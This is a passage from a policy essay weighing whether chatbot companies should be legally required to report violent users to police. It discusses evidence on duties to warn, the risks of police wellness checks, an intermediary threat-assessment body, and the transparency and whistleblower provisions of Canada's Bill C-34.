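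People may also stop confiding in chatbots if they expect to be reported. There is some evidence of this in therapy. The economist Griffin Edwards, in *Doing Their Duty* (2014), compared American states before and after they adopted rules like Tarasoff and estimated that mandatory duties to warn increased homicides by 5%. Edwards suggested that this was because patients avoided treatment or therapists avoided dangerous patients. The estimate depends on differences between states that may have had other causes, and it shouldn't be applied directly to chatbots, which do not treat anyone. It does show that a duty meant to save lives could also lead to deaths.

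OpenAI has said publicly since August 2025 that it may refer violent users to the police, and ChatGPT has continued to grow. This growth is weak reassurance, because total user numbers don't measure whether troubled people have become more guarded. People who want to avoid monitoring can also run a freely available model on their own computer, where no company sees the conversation. A reporting law would therefore miss some of the people who plan attacks most carefully, though many attackers aren't careful.

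Police visits can be deadly. In June 2020 an officer in Edmundston, New Brunswick, shot and killed Chantel Moore, a 26-year-old Indigenous woman from British Columbia, during a wellness check. Mental health workers could make some of these visits instead of armed officers. But a law that requires companies to report threats without changing how police respond would send more officers to the homes of people in distress.

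The child abuse reporting system also shows how volume can make reports less useful. In *The Strengths and Weaknesses of the Online Child Safety Ecosystem* (2024), Grossman, Pfefferkorn and colleagues at Stanford found that American officers received more reports than they could investigate and often couldn't tell which were urgent. Many reports lacked basic information. The threat of a fine gives companies a reason to report quickly, but not necessarily to write useful reports.

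Fining companies that don't report threats to the police looks hard to justify until companies publish enough data to estimate how many reports would be false alarms. The case is stronger for a narrower duty, which could require companies to have trained people review serious flags and to report when those reviewers conclude that someone is likely to kill, even if they don't know when. This duty would have covered the June case if the families' account of what OpenAI's investigators concluded is correct.

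### A body between the companies and the police

Many of the objections are to sending an uncertain case straight to a police officer. Parliament could instead require companies to send such cases to a threat assessment team, which would make its own inquiries and involve officers only if necessary. Such a team could have connected Van Rootselaar's conversations with the fire, the hospital stays and the guns in her home, which OpenAI couldn't do.

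Britain has a somewhat similar unit, the Fixated Threat Assessment Centre, which police and the National Health Service set up in 2006 to assess people with an obsessive interest in politicians or the royal family. Its staff can look at both police and health information, and they often arrange psychiatric care instead of an arrest. Its task is much narrower than reviewing a chatbot's users, so its methods might not work at that scale.

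Such a body would need new legislation. The American emergency exception covers disclosures to government bodies, so an independent charity wouldn't qualify. PIPEDA's exception allows disclosure to any person who needs the information, but only in an emergency, and the body would mostly be useful for cases that aren't clearly emergencies. It would also hold sensitive files on many people who had done nothing wrong, so Parliament would have to limit how long it kept the files and who else could see them.

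The team might not need the whole conversation at first. In *Smith v. Jones*, three dissenting judges would have let the psychiatrist share his opinion that the man was dangerous, but not the incriminating details the man had confessed. A company could similarly send a short account of its concern and withhold the rest until the team asked for it. This would protect users better, though a poor summary could leave out an important detail.

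Bill C-34 doesn't create a body like this. The Commission would regulate companies, not assess their users. But its guidelines must cover how reports reach the RCMP, so it could recommend sending them to a specialist unit so that local detachments don't have to judge chatbot conversations alone.

### Making companies publish their rules and figures

Parliament could also require companies to disclose how they handle threats without telling them whom to report. Section 58 of the bill would require each chatbot company to give the Commission a digital safety plan describing any criteria it uses for contacting the police and how many reports it made, to which agencies and in what circumstances. The plan would also cover the staff and other resources the company devotes to its duties under the bill.

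With this information, the Commission could have seen before the shooting how much weight OpenAI gave to a target and a date. It could also compare companies to find any that reported almost nobody. To learn how many users a company had banned for violence but not reported, it would have to use its power to ask for more information. It also might not learn about any particular case.

The public would see less of the companies' plans than the Commission would. Companies would have to publish their plans, but without the circumstances of police reports, and they could leave out trade secrets and confidential technical information. Some of this secrecy is sensible, but OpenAI might try to use the exception for confidential information to withhold its criteria altogether. The Commission would still have the full plans, so it could at least judge whether the rules were reasonable.

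The bill would also let employees who think their company is failing in its duties write to the Commission and ask it to keep their names secret. But only "a person in Canada" can make such a submission, and the plaintiffs say nearly everyone who reviewed Van Rootselaar's account worked in California. The bill also does not require companies to call the police, so even a reviewer in Canada might have had no breach to report.
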